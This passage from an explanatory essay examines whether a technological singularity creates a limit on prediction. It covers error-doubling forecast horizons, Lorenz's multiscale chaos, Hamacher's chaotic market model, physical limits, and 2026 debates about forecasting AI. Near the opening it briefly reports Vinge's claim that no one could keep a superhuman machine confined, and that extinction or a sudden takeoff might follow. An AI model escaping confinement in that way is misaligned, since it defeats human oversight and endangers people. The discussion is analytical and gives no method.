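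Yudkowsky later pointed out that a strict horizon rules out confident claims about what lies beyond it, and this also applies to Vinge. In the 1993 essay, Vinge expects minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, names human extinction as one possibility, and argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. These are reasonable guesses, but he could make them only with models that, by his own definition, people will have to discard.

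### What a longer forecast costs

A prediction horizon limits forecasters, who have too little information about the present and too little computing power to work out what follows from it. Unlike a shortage of food or chips, which can slow growth, it doesn't slow anything, because a storm or an AI system develops in the same way whether or not anyone foresees it.

Suppose a forecast begins with an error of size δ, and the error doubles every T days. It reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, Δ, after

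horizon = T·log₂(Δ/δ)

With T = 2 days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

The computation needed rises even faster. A weather model divides the air into boxes. Halving their width in all three directions gives eight times as many boxes, and the model has to update them twice as often, so it needs 16 times as much computation. The table is based on the assumption that errors shrink in proportion to the width of the boxes.

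| Improvement in accuracy | Extra days of forecast | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 10¹² times |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 | 10²⁴ times |

AI chips' performance per dollar has been improving by 49% a year. At that rate, the 20 extra days would become affordable in about 69 years.

A superintelligence would face the same limits on prediction. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that two critics, Anderson and Lawrence, argue that limits on predictability imply limits on intelligence. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), Lawrence points out that Bostrom is concerned with the effects of intelligence over thirty years or more, which are hard to predict. The argument is strong for anything that behaves like the weather. A machine with instruments a million times better than ours could forecast the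 weather only 40 days further ahead.

But an agent can often reach a goal without predicting much. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, because it corrects each change in temperature as it happens. A chess program can win without knowing what its opponent will play. If a superhuman machine kept adjusting its actions in this way, small accidents would affect the outcome less, and anyone who knew the machine's goal could predict the outcome more easily.

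Small causes would then matter most at the beginning, when they might determine the machine's goal. In Bostrom's picture, Maxwell's ridge would separate two possible final states. Vinge makes a similar point by comparing the start of the singularity to the start of an avalanche. He thinks people cannot prevent the singularity but can influence how it starts, although they may not know which nudge is right.

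### When better measurements stop helping

In the example above, a forecaster with enough resources can always predict more days ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is impossible for some systems. Air moves on many scales, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors grow faster on the smaller scales. A mistake about a gust soon spoils the forecast for the cloud around it, then for the storm, and then for the whole weather system. If the forecaster measures finer details, the first mistake is on a smaller scale, but it spreads to larger scales more quickly.

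Suppose that measuring details half as large extends the forecast by five days the first time, by 2.5 days the second time, by 1.25 days the third, and so on. All the extensions together add up to ten days, however fine the measurements become. (These times meet Ord's Zeno condition, so an error can cross infinitely many scales in a finite time.)

In Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, the limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. If the small motions have too little energy, the limit disappears, because errors spread slowly enough that better measurements keep extending the forecast.

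Nobody has established which kind of system the history of technology is. It would resemble Lorenz's atmosphere if one researcher's chance remark could change a project, then a company and then the whole industry, with changes spreading faster at smaller scales. But several people often have the same idea at about the same time, which makes each of them matter less.

### Hamacher's market

Hamacher objected that the growth models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil left out competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. In his own market model, as Sandberg describes it, D(q) is the price at which buyers will take a quantity q, and S(q) is the price at which sellers will supply it. Then

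p_(t+1) = D(q_t) and q_(t+1) = S⁻¹(p_(t+1))

The quantity on sale sets the price, which sets the next quantity. If supply and demand are straight lines and supply is steeper, each swing is smaller than the last and the market settles.

Curved lines can produce chaos. For illustration, take a telephone network, which is worth more to each customer as others join, until the market fills up and the price falls. Let D(q) = 4q(1 − q) and S(q) = q, where q is a share of the largest possible market. The two equations combine into

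q_(t+1) = 4·q_t·(1 − q_t)

On this curve, a small error doubles each season on average. A forecaster who knows both curves exactly, and knows the starting quantity to one part in a million, can no longer predict the market after about 20 seasons. Knowing the quantity to one part in a billion adds only ten more seasons. But the forecaster can still say that the quantity will average half the maximum over the long run, and that it will be above 90% of the maximum in about a fifth of all seasons.

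Hamacher then varied the curves to imitate new products replacing old ones, and found that prediction horizons became more likely. This suggests that rapid technical change could make an economy harder to forecast even if nobody were more intelligent than people are today. The evidence is limited because the model covers only the price and quantity of a single product.

*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a broader model, which includes inventories and prevents people from consuming more than firms produce. The standard balance of supply and demand still exists in the model, but the economy may be unable to reach it. Booms and busts can then continue indefinitely without outside shocks.

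### What physics lets a forecaster say

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who took part in the 1998 exchange, argued that some resistance always turns a singularity into an ordinary curve. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, and said that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably that it suggests infinity. Benford's objection doesn't refute Vinge's claim about prediction, because people could fail to understand a finite mind.

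Physical limits make forecasting easier. A forecaster who knows nothing about a superhuman mind still knows that it cannot affect the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, in less than 4.2 years. If it ran on room-temperature computers powered by all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it could erase at most about 6×10³⁷ bits a second. These predictions hold whatever the machine's goals are and however intelligent it becomes.

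They also leave many different futures possible. Sunlight delivers 8,500 times as much power to the Earth as people now use, so the energy limit allows both a world slightly richer than today's and one that machines have completely rebuilt. To choose between those, a forecaster needs to know something about the machines' abilities and goals.

### Forecasting AI in 2026

Altman revived the horizon metaphor in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he begins by declaring that humanity is past the event horizon. Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, and nobody outside can see what is inside. Altman seems to mean that there is no way back. He can hardly mean that nobody can predict what comes next, because he goes on to forecast AI systems that find new insights in 2026 and robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027.

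By the summer of 2026, people disagreed about whether the singularity had already begun and whether AI research would set off an intelligence explosion. Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Much of the rest is about quantities, such as the returns to research, that better data from AI companies could help estimate more precisely. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence for a fixed limit on what forecasters can predict.

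Older forecasts have a poor record. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and so did the thirty years given at the start of Vinge's essay, although his range of 2005 to 2030 still has about four years left. Vinge gave definite years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Finney and colleagues record that in 1998 Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was a future with no singularity because programmers fail to manage complexity. Sandberg notes that experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting even when no singularity is involved.

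Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's 13 commentators, suggested that forecasters concentrate on whatever is about to peak, because that is when a trend is most impressive. They watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computing, and each time all of history seemed to have been leading up to that trend. Vinge accepted this but thought computing deserved special attention because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. That is a good reason to watch computing, but it isn't a basis for predicting when such intelligence will arrive.
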